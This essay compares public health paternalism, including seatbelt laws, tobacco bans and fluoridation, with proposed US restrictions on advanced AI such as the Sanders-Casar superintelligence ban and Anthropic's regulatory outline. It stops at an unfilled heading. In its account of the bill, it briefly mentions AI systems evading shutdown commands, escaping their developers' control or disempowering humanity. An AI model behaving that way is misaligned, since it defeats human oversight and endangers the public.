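# Public health paternalism as a model for restricting AI

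## What does it mean to protect a whole population for its own good?

Public health paternalism is the practice of protecting people's health, through laws or public services, without asking each of them to agree. Seatbelt laws, restrictions on tobacco and the addition of fluoride to drinking water are the usual examples. Each affects millions of people, including those who know the risk and would rather take it. A bill now before legislators in the United States would pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban some of it. The older measures are a tempting precedent because governments have overridden individual choice for the sake of safety before, and most people have come to tolerate it.

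That last clause is about acceptance, which is separate from whether a government was right to act. A population can get used to a bad rule or resent a good one for decades. Anyone who cites seatbelts in favor of an AI pause has to decide whether the example is supposed to show that the public would come to accept a pause or that a pause would be justified.

### Paternalism and the harm principle

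Paternalism means interfering with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. An act that lacks any of these three features is not paternalism. A judge who jails a burglar interferes without consent, but for the good of other people. A surgeon who operates on a willing patient has consent. A health ministry that prints leaflets about lung cancer does not interfere with smokers' choices.

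The classic case against it is John Stuart Mill's, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle holds that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," he wrote. Friends and officials may advise, argue and plead, and then they have to stop. (Mill exempted children.)

Mill accepted interference in one kind of case. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought the official may grab him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. People who retell the story often leave out Mill's next point, that when the danger is only a possibility, the traveler alone can judge whether the crossing is worth it, so the official may only warn him. Risks from advanced AI are possibilities of this kind, and a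 strict follower of Mill would ask why a warning is not enough.

The bridge example underlies a distinction that the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed at length in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are uninformed or not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary ones. Grabbing the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe is soft paternalism. Grabbing him after he has read the engineer's report and decided to cross anyway is hard paternalism, which far more people object to.

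Tobacco shows why it can matter whether a restriction counts as soft or hard paternalism. Most smokers start in their teens, and nicotine is addictive, so a defender of tobacco control can say that the choice to smoke was never fully voluntary and that restricting it is only soft paternalism. This argument fails for a smoker who started at forty knowing the risks, but it still applies to the others.

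### One patient and a million

Doctors encountered the problem of paternalism when treating individual patients. For example, a doctor might give a blood transfusion to a patient who has refused it on religious grounds. Beforehand, she can explain the danger, check that he understands it, and hear him explicitly refuse. If she still gives the transfusion, she overrules the refusal of one identifiable person.

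A population-level measure is a rule or service that applies to everyone in a population, whatever each person's risk or wishes. Nobody takes each person through the steps a doctor follows with a patient, because that would be impossible. A waterworks, for example, cannot send fluoride only to the houses that want it. People consent through elections, if at all, and someone who was outvoted has not consented in the sense a doctor would recognize.

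The word "paternalism" applies differently when a law covers a whole population. A seatbelt law takes almost nothing from people who favor it or would have buckled up anyway. It interferes with those who object, who may be a handful of people or nearly half the town. The law is also soft paternalism toward a driver who has never thought about crashes and hard paternalism toward one who has studied them and still dislikes the belt. Legislators have different motives too. Some vote for the law to save the driver, others because an unbelted body can injure the passenger in front, and others to reduce hospital costs. Since most laws of this kind have several justifications at once, it is safer to call a *justification* paternalistic than a law.

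### Whose choice the measure restricts

In the transfusion case, the person who loses the choice is also the person who benefits. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in his article "Paternalism" (1972), calls a measure pure paternalism when it restricts the same people it is meant to benefit, and his examples include seatbelts. Laws often restrict one group, such as sellers, to protect another, such as buyers, from risks the second group might accept. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism.

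In this report, an AI pause is a mandatory, temporary halt to developing AI systems above a set level of computing power or capability. Here is how it compares with the three public health measures.

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Whom it protects | Kind of paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt law | Drivers and passengers | The same drivers and passengers | Pure |
| Tobacco sales ban | Shops and manufacturers directly; smokers through loss of supply | Smokers and people who might start | Impure |
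| Water fluoridation | Everyone on the supply, who can no longer get plain water from the tap | The same people, children above all | Pure, or close to it |
| AI pause | Developers directly; everyone else through products they do not get | The public, including people who never use AI | Impure, in so far as it is paternalism at all |

An AI pause is more like a tobacco sales ban than a seatbelt law. A seatbelt law puts a duty on the person it protects, who feels the belt on every journey and can break the law by leaving it off. An ordinary chatbot user would have no duties under a pause and could not violate it, but she would stop getting newer models. That may be a smaller imposition than a seatbelt or a much larger one, depending on what those models would have done for her, so it needs to be assessed separately.

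An old objection to the category of impure paternalism is that a government that stops a company from selling something that makes people ill is preventing harm to others, just as it is when it stops a factory from poisoning a river. On this view, Mill would have no complaint and the word "paternalism" would be unnecessary. Dworkin anticipated the objection and answered it with the example of cigarettes. Smokers can avoid the smoke, since the harm requires their cooperation, while people downstream of the factory cannot avoid the poison. Dworkin thought it hypocritical to pretend that a ban on manufacturing cigarettes was ordinary pollution control.

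His test gives the opposite result for much of the case against advanced AI. Refusing to use a chatbot does not protect anyone from a weapon that someone else builds with a model, or from a system that escapes its developer's control. To that extent a pause is harm prevention, and the public health precedents for restricting informed adults don't apply. They are relevant to the many people who would knowingly accept some risk of disaster for faster medical progress or higher incomes, because a pause overrides that choice partly for their own good.

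### The bill in Congress

The most sweeping restriction under discussion in December 2026 is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions are still in committee. People in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development when the bill was introduced, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

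The bill joins a pause to a ban, and they work differently enough that it is worth taking them apart.

The pause depends on how much computing went into training an AI system. The Standard reported that the House version generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic calculations, and that a new secretary of AI would adjust the figure every year. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the pace of a leading AI processor of 2023, would need about 317 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI used about twice the threshold to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the threshold is well below the computing used for the most advanced models.

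Above the line, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model), or deploy one they had not already released. The pause has no fixed end date, though its sponsors intend it to be temporary. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the safety rules, so its length would depend on funding from Congress and the department's hiring.

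"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to the Scripps News article *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Under the reported terms, he is right about models already on sale, which the pause would leave in place. But companies could not improve any of those models that were over the threshold, so users would no longer get updates to them.

After the pause, a licensing system would take effect. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and approval before each release, and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities, Scripps News reported. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

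The ban is permanent, and what it covers depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have worded in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's first announcement on September 3, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The wording was narrower by the day the bill was introduced. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". An AI that equaled a competent person at many tasks but surpassed people at none would meet the September 3 definition but not the later one. Both versions add a separate test for systems capable of disempowering humanity,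 including by overthrowing the government.

The prohibition also covers systems below superintelligence that have any of the precursor traits described by HK01, a Hong Kong news site, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*: evading a shutdown command, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). The sponsors complain in their press release that AI models can already automate research toward smarter AI. If they are right, part of the permanent ban would apply to present-day practice.

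The bill's pause resembles a ban on tobacco sales, but its permanent ban on superintelligence goes further. A sales ban leaves smokers free to own and smoke any cigarettes they can find. Tom's Guide reported that the superintelligence ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such a system, and HK01 reported that it would also cover owning or funding one. This part of the bill is closer to prohibition because it would restrict would-be users directly, as drug laws restrict people who possess drugs.

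Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, and employees without decision-making power could be barred from the industry for 10 years. A company could lose its charter and its assets. The sponsors would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere.

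The sponsors' stated reasons are mostly about harm to others. Casar spoke of "a few billionaires" whose technology endangers countless lives, and Sanders of CEOs who write their own rules. Some people inside the companies agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In these remarks, neither sponsor addresses citizens who hear these warnings and still want the technology.

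### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for on November 30

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published his own outline for federal legislation on November 30. He wanted AI development to go slower, but in the outline he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

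His outline has five rules, which the Greek outlet InfoCom set out in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026):

1. Developers would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Outside evaluators would work within the companies with the access that employees have.
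4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later models.
5. The pace of development would depend on the state of the safeguards: the government could block the training or operation of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security.

The waiting period would bar a company from one use of a model it had already finished, but nothing in the rule as reported would keep that model from customers in the meantime. It most resembles a factory safety rule, which binds the manufacturer and which shoppers never notice. The fifth rule is the one that could turn into an AI pause, but it would stop one developer at a time, and only when safeguards had fallen behind. Sanders and Casar would instead halt every developer over the threshold on the first day and make the government's rules the condition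 for restarting.

Anthropic and the sponsors set nearly the same threshold. Anthropic's policy framework, published in June, also starts from 10^25 operations, but it covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The bill would therefore cover small laboratories that cross the computing threshold but are exempt under Anthropic's framework. Anthropic also wants regulators to eventually measure capabilities instead of counting operations, because it expects dangerous models to require less computing power over time.

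Amodei would let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and injured people could still sue a company that complied. He pairs these proposals with tighter controls on China, including a block on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. He argues that a secure American lead would give companies room to be careful.

OpenAI also appealed on November 30 for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. If lawmakers made such a limit permanent, it would cap AI capability, which would make it closer to the superintelligence ban than to any of Amodei's five rules.

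Two milder bipartisan bills are also before Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The Trump administration's position is even less restrictive. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

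### Why a company's own delay is different

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. According to InfoCom, the company wants to better protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and better align the model with what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay. The company also plans to try a 14-day version of the waiting period, which he wants the law to set at 60 to 90 days.

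None of this is paternalism toward the public. A company that delays its own product is governing its own conduct, and its customers were never entitled to the product sooner. They can also go elsewhere. When the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, smokers could still buy them from other shops. A law against selling cigarettes would have stopped those shops from selling them too.

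The case gets harder if every leading developer delays together, because the customer then has no alternative and the agreement looks to her much like a statute. Dworkin later allowed that an omission can count as paternalistic interference, so the companies could be acting paternalistically even if they are only withholding a product. Whether they are depends on their motive. Guarding a model's weights against theft, or keeping the model under control, mainly protects people other than the customer who wants it sooner. She could fairly complain of paternalism only if the companies thought the product was safe for everyone else but withheld it because they had decided it was bad for her.

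Amodei does not think voluntary restraint will hold. He argues that one company's retreat from its commitments is enough to endanger the public. This argument for law rests on coordination among developers and does not require paternalism.

### Earlier borrowings from public health

The people drafting these rules took their models from other fields. Sanders said he based the prison terms on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Amodei's example in June was the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before the planes fly. A few writers have instead applied public health ideas to AI governance, including in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* and a commentary from the O'Neill Institute, a center for health law at Georgetown University.

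The model lawmakers choose for restricting AI affects which objections they are ready to answer. Nuclear law deals with objects that almost no private citizen wants to own, and aircraft inspection deals with defects that every passenger would want found. Neither offers much guidance on adults who understand the risk and want the product anyway. Public health officials have had to answer such people over cigarettes, seatbelts and tap water, and their field has long debated when officials may overrule them.

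## When do public health ethicists think coercion is justified?

Most public health ethicists think that a government may sometimes force people to do something for the sake of health, but that it must give them a good reason each time. In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) give an influential account of what makes a reason good enough. They start with a list of moral considerations in public health, including preventing harm, respecting liberty, protecting privacy and sharing burdens fairly. None of these always outranks the rest, and they doubt that any formula could settle every conflict between them. They propose five conditions for cases where protecting health means infringing something else on the list.

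### The five conditions

Effectiveness means that the measure will probably protect people's health. A policy that infringes liberty and has little chance of working is wrong, however good its aim. Ethicists differ over how much doubt is acceptable. Nancy Kass, one of the ten, had set a stricter standard in her own framework the year before. *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* (ten Have, de Beaufort and colleagues, 2010) reports that she would allow a coercive program only where the need is clear and good data show that it works. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, is more lenient. Its *policy process and practice* allows officials to act without robust evidence as long as they gather it as they go. An AI pause, which no government has tried, would be much easier to justify under the Nuffield Council's rule than under Kass's.

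A measure is proportionate when its probable health benefits outweigh all its infringements and bad side effects. Kass adds that a measure needs a larger expected benefit if its burden is heavier or falls unevenly. The burden of a pause would fall very unevenly, since companies above the computing threshold would have to stop their main work, while most people's losses would be much harder to quantify. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2022) says officials should also weigh how certain the evidence is and what the people affected think.

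The next condition, which Childress and colleagues call necessity, is that no gentler policy would work. If people with tuberculosis will finish their treatment when a clinic offers them incentives, then, other things being equal, the state should not detain them to make sure they finish it. Anyone who favors detention must give reasons for thinking that gentler options would fail, but doesn't have to try them first. Some of the colleagues thought "necessity" was too strong a word for this condition.

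The principle of least infringement requires choosing the least restrictive measure that would work. "Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain" applies it to privacy and confidentiality as well as liberty, so a health department that has to disclose a patient's diagnosis should tell only the people who need to know.

The least infringement condition is hard to distinguish from necessity. Allen and Selgelid (2017) argue in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* that the two are logically equivalent, because a measure's burdens are necessary only if no equally effective alternative imposes lighter ones. They reject the idea that necessity determines the kind of measure (a tax rather than a ban, say) while least infringement determines its strength. A million-percent tax on sugary drinks would effectively be a ban, and a tax that applied only in poor districts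 could be more unjust than a ban that applied to everyone. If they are right, meeting both conditions gives a bill no more justification than meeting one.

The principle of least infringement can only be used to choose between measures that are equally effective. If mandatory testing restricts AI developers less than a pause but also prevents fewer disasters, the principle cannot settle the choice, which again depends on proportionality. The result also depends on how the goal is worded. In *Snakes and Ladders*, Dawson (2016) asks what would stop officials who want a harsher policy from adopting a more ambitious goal. Few measures short of a halt could rule out an AI catastrophe, but testing and audits remain options if the goal is to make one much less likely.

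The last of the five conditions, public justification, requires officials to explain the infringement to the people it affects, in terms those people could in principle accept. Childress and colleagues see this as a matter of respect and a way to keep the public's trust. They want officials to consult people while drafting a policy as well as defend it afterwards, and they allow officials to withhold information only in rare cases, such as a serious national security concern.

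The debate over testing pregnant women for HIV shows how the conditions apply. Early in the epidemic, some people called for compulsory tests, especially in "high risk" communities. Doctors had no effective treatment to offer and knew of no drug that could protect the baby, and the ten judge that the proposal failed all five conditions. Then researchers found that zidovudine (AZT) could stop a woman from passing the virus to her child. Everyone's rights were the same as before, but the new evidence about what a test could achieve made the case for some kind of screening strong. The debate moved on to whether to compel women in high-risk communities to be tested or offer a voluntary test to all pregnant women.

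People who explain why public health laws succeeded usually credit low burden, clear evidence and democratic enactment. Low burden falls under proportionality, clear evidence mainly under effectiveness, and democratic enactment under public justification, though a vote alone doesn't supply the reasons that "Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain" calls for. This explanation omits necessity and least infringement. A law could impose little burden, have good evidence behind it and be popular even though an information leaflet would have worked just as well.

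### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council offered a simpler tool in 2007. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* sets out eight kinds of policy as the rungs of a ladder, with the least intrusive at the bottom:

1. Do nothing, or only monitor the situation, as when officials count flu cases without acting on them.
2. Provide information, such as a campaign to get people to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day.
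3. Enable choice, for instance with free fruit in schools or a program that helps smokers quit.
4. Change the default, as a restaurant does when it serves a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as a tax break on bicycles that people ride to work.
6. Impose disincentives, such as a tax on cigarettes.
7. Restrict choice, for example by taking unhealthy ingredients out of food.
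8. Eliminate choice, as in the compulsory isolation of patients with infectious diseases.

Interventions on higher rungs need stronger justification. An AI pause would fall on two rungs, because it would eliminate a choice for developers over the threshold but only restrict choice for customers, who would keep the existing models. For customers, it would resemble a rule against an ingredient, which changes the products available to buy.

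Critics object that a ladder makes doing nothing look like the neutral starting point. The council anticipated this and wrote that deciding to do nothing is itself a value judgment. A country without speed limits or drink-driving limits, for example, would have more road deaths. Dawson thinks the ladder image undermines this caveat, because if the rungs differ only in how much they restrict liberty, the natural way to use it is to start at the bottom and move up each time a policy fails. He gives the example of rising alcohol use. There may be good evidence that information makes no difference, and higher prices burden the poor most, so shorter opening hours might be both more effective and fairer, even though they are higher up the ladder.

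Dawson is referring to the British coalition government, whose white paper on public health drew on the ladder, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *council cited in white paper on public health* noted at the time. He says ministers used the ladder to justify voluntary deals with industry and an emphasis on information.

The order of the rungs is also open to question. The ladder ranks a cycle lane above a leaflet, even though the lane gives people an option they didn't have before. In *A balanced intervention ladder*, Griffiths and West (2015) propose replacing it with a two-sided ladder, on which some interventions count as gains in autonomy.

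Dawson is right about the starting point. Climbing one rung at a time makes sense only if a government can notice and recover from the damage each failure does. If ministers find that leaflets haven't reduced drinking, they can raise the alcohol tax a few years later. They couldn't try again after a mistake that killed everyone or put an AI system permanently beyond human control. The ladder is still useful for comparing how intrusive policies are, which is the main use the council intended.

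### Rights, totals and the common good

Officials who follow the five conditions still have to decide how much liberty weighs, and philosophers give them very different answers.

Mill gave individual liberty great weight, and Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024) reduce his reasons to two fears in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*. States may abuse their power in the name of protecting people, and they may be mistaken about what is good for those people. Glod, a libertarian critic of paternalism, illustrates the first fear with Prohibition, when sincere campaigners against alcohol ended up on the same side as the bootleggers who profited from the ban. He also gives the usual reply that officials can abuse any law. Some police forces use traffic fines to raise money, but few people conclude that there should be no traffic laws.

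Both fears are about what tends to happen, so an honest and well-informed government could remove them. Many people would still object. In Parry, Tahzib and Begon's *Perspectives on Paternalism and Public Health* (2022), Jessica Begon and Jonathan Parry describe a case like the forced transfusion, except that the doctor treats the patient while he is asleep and he never finds out. They expect most readers to think that she wronged him in some way beyond the assault and the deception. She may have insulted him by judging him unfit to run his own life, or the decision may have been his to make even if he would have made it badly.

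Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, defends a view of this last kind. She thinks adults have a right to take risks with themselves, and that officials should respect it as doctors respect a refusal of treatment. In "Seat Belt Mandates and Paternalism" (2017), she concludes that even seatbelt laws are unjust. Yet she supports compulsory vaccination, because people who refuse a vaccine put bystanders at risk, which she likens to firing a gun into the air in celebration. On her account, an AI developer has no right to expose people to a catastrophe they never agreed to risk. Her argument also supports a patient's right to follow a chatbot's medical advice against her doctor's, since that risk is her own.

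In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that officials should judge a policy by its total effect on people's welfare, because they have to work with averages and totals. An official who sets a tobacco tax, for example, has never met most of the smokers who will pay it.

Dan Beauchamp, a health policy scholar, supports similar policies for a different reason. In "Community" (1985), he treats health and safety as a common good that people share as members of a community. On this view, a limit on alcohol sales regulates a practice of the whole group without judging individual drinkers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* offers him some support by describing the benefits of public health as hard to divide into individual shares. But it adds that the burdens and benefits often appear to fall unevenly on different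 groups.

That unevenness is a problem for both men's arguments. A policy with large total benefits can ruin a few people, and a majority can always call what it wants the common good. Goodin's method suits a danger that would affect everyone at once, but it requires figures for how likely a disaster is, how much a pause would lower the odds, and what people would lose by waiting.

### Conly's defense of hard paternalism

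Most defenders of public health laws try to show that the laws are not hard paternalism, but Conly (2013) defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy*. She relies on findings from psychology and behavioral economics that people make predictable errors in reasoning, and that these errors keep them from reaching their own goals. She would grab a man's arm if he were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and wouldn't listen to her. She thinks many ordinary choices are essentially like his. About a fifth of American adults smoked when she wrote, despite the warnings, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, and make restaurants serve smaller portions.

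The man with the antifreeze doesn't know what he is drinking, so stopping him is only soft paternalism. Stopping a smoker who has read the warning on the packet is more contentious. Conly answers that no clear line separates the informed from the uninformed, because most people "sort of know" the risks they run, without a vivid sense of what lung cancer or a head injury would be like.

She opposes letting officials choose people's goals for them, and she sets four tests for a ban. The activity has to conflict with the person's own long-term ends, the ban has to work, its benefits have to outweigh its burdens (including the psychological burden of being stopped), and it has to be the most efficient way to prevent the activity. The first three are close to effectiveness and proportionality. The fourth replaces least infringement with efficiency, which matters because the most efficient measure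 may be harsh. She also insists on an elected government, arguing that because everyone has the same weaknesses, they give no group a claim to rule the others.

Restrictions on advanced AI easily meet her first test if the danger is real, since hardly anyone wants to die in a catastrophe. But the bystander in her story knows what is in the glass, and doctors know what cigarettes do, while experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A citizen who wants development to continue may have made no error, because they may have listened to the experts and sided with the optimists among them.

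Research on bias doesn't settle who is wrong about AI. People tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced, which would make them too relaxed about AI, and to overrate vivid and dreadful dangers, which would make them too afraid of it. Officials and AI researchers have the same tendencies. Conly argues against autocracy on the grounds that everyone makes mistakes, but that also means a whole society, including its regulators, could make the same mistake, with no better-informed bystander to stop it.

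Amodei's argument for binding every developer by law doesn't depend on Conly's, because a company can reason well and still stay in a race it thinks is reckless.

### Borrowing a justification from another measure

An argument that justifies one coercive measure may not justify another. Johnson and colleagues examined four justifications common in Western bioethics: the harm principle, paternalism, the public interest, and a duty to rescue others when it requires little sacrifice. They applied them to HIV testing in Malawi, vaccine mandates in South Africa and bans on antibiotics for livestock in the European Union. All four seemed plausible in theory but had limits in these cases, so they conclude that each coercive policy needs a justification that fits its context. The strength of a paternalistic argument, for example, may depend on a population's moral outlook and on whether the state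 is legitimate. They add that some coercive policies already in force may lack an adequate justification, which would mean those policies can't help justify restrictions on AI.

Childress and colleagues give precedent a larger role. They think officials should compare a new proposal with cases where there is a fairly settled moral consensus, and should treat similar cases alike. The two positions are compatible if officials use precedents to work out what to ask about a new proposal. Someone who defends an AI pause can cite seatbelt laws to show that the objections of informed adults are not always decisive. She has to show separately that a pause would work, that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks and that no milder measure would be enough.

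The United States Supreme Court skipped that second step in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), when it upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilize people it labeled feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes relied on an earlier ruling about smallpox vaccination, whose principle he called "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes." But smallpox spreads from person to person, and the vaccine left most people with a sore arm, whereas sterilization permanently took away a woman's ability to have children and was based on a mistaken theory of heredity.

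### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Most Americans lived with compulsory sterilization laws for decades. About thirty states passed them, doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people under them, and Virginia did not repeal its law until 1974. Laws that kept women out of certain jobs, which Glod lists among historical examples of paternalism, also seemed normal to many people for a long time.

People can come to accept a law for reasons that have little to do with its merits. They arrange their lives around it and forget the alternative. The people it harms may be too few or too powerless for anyone to hear their complaints. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the law, so its supporters can credit it with whatever goes well. If Congress passed an AI pause and no disaster followed, many people would conclude that the pause had worked, even though there would also have been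 no disaster if there had never been any danger.

Public resistance is poor evidence that a coercive policy is unjustified. In 1854, when Edwin Chadwick was pressing for basic sanitation in England, a London newspaper declared that it would rather risk cholera than be "bullied into health", according to the foreword to Parry and colleagues' collection. Chadwick was right about the need for sewers. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics allows for such cases. It wants coercive policies to have a democratic mandate, but it denies that good government means simply following the public vote, especially where the scientific evidence is complex.

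People know how much a rule bothers them, so if drivers stop complaining about seatbelts after a few years, that is decent evidence that the burden is light. Their acceptance doesn't show whether seatbelts save lives, which has to be learned from crash statistics.

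## Why did seatbelt laws win acceptance?

Few people in Britain now mind the seatbelt law, but Parliament took eight years and at least ten attempts to pass it. Parliament had earlier approved compulsory motorcycle helmets, which are more of a nuisance to wear, with hardly any opposition. *Paternalism in Historical Context* (Weston, 2023) uses records of parliamentary debates to explain why the two laws were received so differently. American lawmakers were having the same argument in those years and twice gave way to the objectors.

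### Britain's ten attempts

When Parliament first debated a helmet bill, in 1956, members asked whether "a man has a right to kill himself" on a motorcycle, and the government preferred persuasion. By 1962 about 30 percent of motorcyclists still rode without a helmet and more than 1,500 were dying each year. Parliament gave the transport secretary the power to make helmets compulsory, with only two MPs objecting, and a later secretary did so in 1973.

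Few MPs rode motorcycles, and most voters didn't either. Most riders were young, so politicians could present the law as adults looking after children. This made it sound like soft paternalism, even though every rider was at least 16.

A seatbelt law would affect far more people than the helmet bill. Carmakers had been required to fit front belts since 1965, but after years of advertising only 30 percent of drivers wore them, so a law would change what most drivers did every day. One critic complained in 1974 that it would "affect half the population". Opponents called it nannying or totalitarian, and accusations of paternalism, which had barely hindered the helmet bill, delayed one seatbelt bill after another.

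Weston also blames the decade. Abortion, homosexuality and attempted suicide had come to look like private matters during the 1960s, and voters were increasingly insistent on running their own lives. The helmet rules of 1973 are good evidence for this part of her explanation. About thirteen MPs attacked them furiously, although the power behind them had passed almost unnoticed eleven years earlier and it still applied only to motorcyclists. (The same MPs did not take up the case of Sikh riders, who could not wear a helmet over a turban and won an exemption three years later.)

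Supporters of a seatbelt law had two main replies. One was that the law wasn't really paternalistic, because an unbelted driver's injuries also burdened other people. Nurses and firefighters had to deal with the bodies, families had to care for the disabled, and the National Health Service had to pay. One peer put the annual cost at £115 million in 1973, and another put it at £40 million the next year, so the exact figures are not reliable. Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative MP, called this "a repulsive argument" because the health service was supposed to share everyone's costs regardless of fault. Enoch Powell objected that the same reasoning could justify punishing any risk a person takes, at home or outside it. He had a point, because although the burden on others was real, mountaineering and overeating also burden other people, and the argument gives no rule for where to stop.

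The other reply was that the law was paternalistic but still worth having, since it took away very little freedom and saved many lives. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, called the belt a "singularly effective restraint on violent forward motion". A few MPs tried the philosophers' argument that drivers weren't choosing freely, because they forgot to buckle up, misjudged the risk, or didn't want to alarm their passengers, but this argument never gained much support.

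By the mid-1970s, surveys found that 60 to 75 percent of the British public would accept a seatbelt law, and bills to introduce one usually won about 60 percent of the votes in Parliament. The bills kept failing because, without the government's support, a determined minority could talk until time ran out. Australia and most of Britain's European neighbors had passed seatbelt laws, and newspapers began to treat a British one as inevitable. Parliament approved it in 1981 as part of a larger transport bill, and it took effect in 1983. Norman Fowler, then transport secretary, disliked the idea, but the prime minister's office wanted to be seen to act on road safety and to contain health spending, and the law cost almost nothing because cars already had seatbelts.

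Weston concludes that the social-cost argument and the sense of inevitability both helped. Her sources record what politicians said in public, which is weaker evidence of what changed their minds. If most were voting in favor all along, they may not have needed much persuading. The sense of inevitability probably mattered most to ministers, who had to decide whether to spend government time on a bill that split their own party.

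### The car that would not start

American carmakers had to fit belts in all new cars from 1968, but most drivers ignored them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, tried publicity and then a buzzer, which drivers defeated by knotting the belt or fastening it behind the seat. From August 1973 the agency required an ignition interlock, a device that kept a new car from starting until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their belts.

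The interlock worked well at first. One survey at 138 sites found that 59 percent of drivers wore belts in 1974 models, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models that had only the buzzer, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). A second survey, in 19 cities, found 67 percent compared with 28. Then people learned to disconnect the interlock. NHTSA might have expected this, because the only study it had commissioned beforehand, which used rental cars, found that a third of drivers would disconnect such a system in their own cars.

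Congress received many angry letters about the interlock rule. The House voted 339 to 49 to eliminate it, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*, and the rule was gone by the end of October 1974. Congress also barred the agency from requiring any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. When researchers later tested an eight-second reminder in rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers buckled up, compared with 12.8 percent of those who had no reminder.

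A seatbelt interlock and a seatbelt law take the same few seconds of effort. But the interlock applied even to a driver who was only idling the engine or moving the car up the driveway, and it gave no one the option of disobeying. During the British debates, the president of the Royal College of Surgeons remarked that anyone would be at liberty to ignore a seatbelt law. Lawmakers could hardly endorse that in public, but people may put up with such laws partly because a driver who hates the belt can leave it off and risk a fine.

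### How the states came to pass seatbelt laws

By two to one, Americans told a 1978 survey that they would rather have automatic protection in new cars, such as air bags, than rules forcing people to buckle up. What they got first was the rules. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to install automatic protection, but promised to drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate seatbelt laws. The carmakers set up an organization called Traffic Safety Now and lobbied hard for the laws. New York passed the first one that year, and by 1992 another 41 states had followed. (The laws never met Dole's condition, so the industry ended up with air bags as well.)

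Elected legislatures passed these laws, so they were democratic in the ordinary sense. But the car industry pushed for them to avoid a more expensive requirement, which the public had recently said it preferred. Carmakers didn't try to block the law in Britain either, so neither country's experience shows how a safety law fares when the companies that make the product oppose it.

Belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992 and 75 percent in 2002, the Transportation Research Board reports. The laws account for only part of that increase. New Hampshire has never required adults to wear a belt, and 56 percent of people there were wearing one by 1998.

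### Do the laws save lives?

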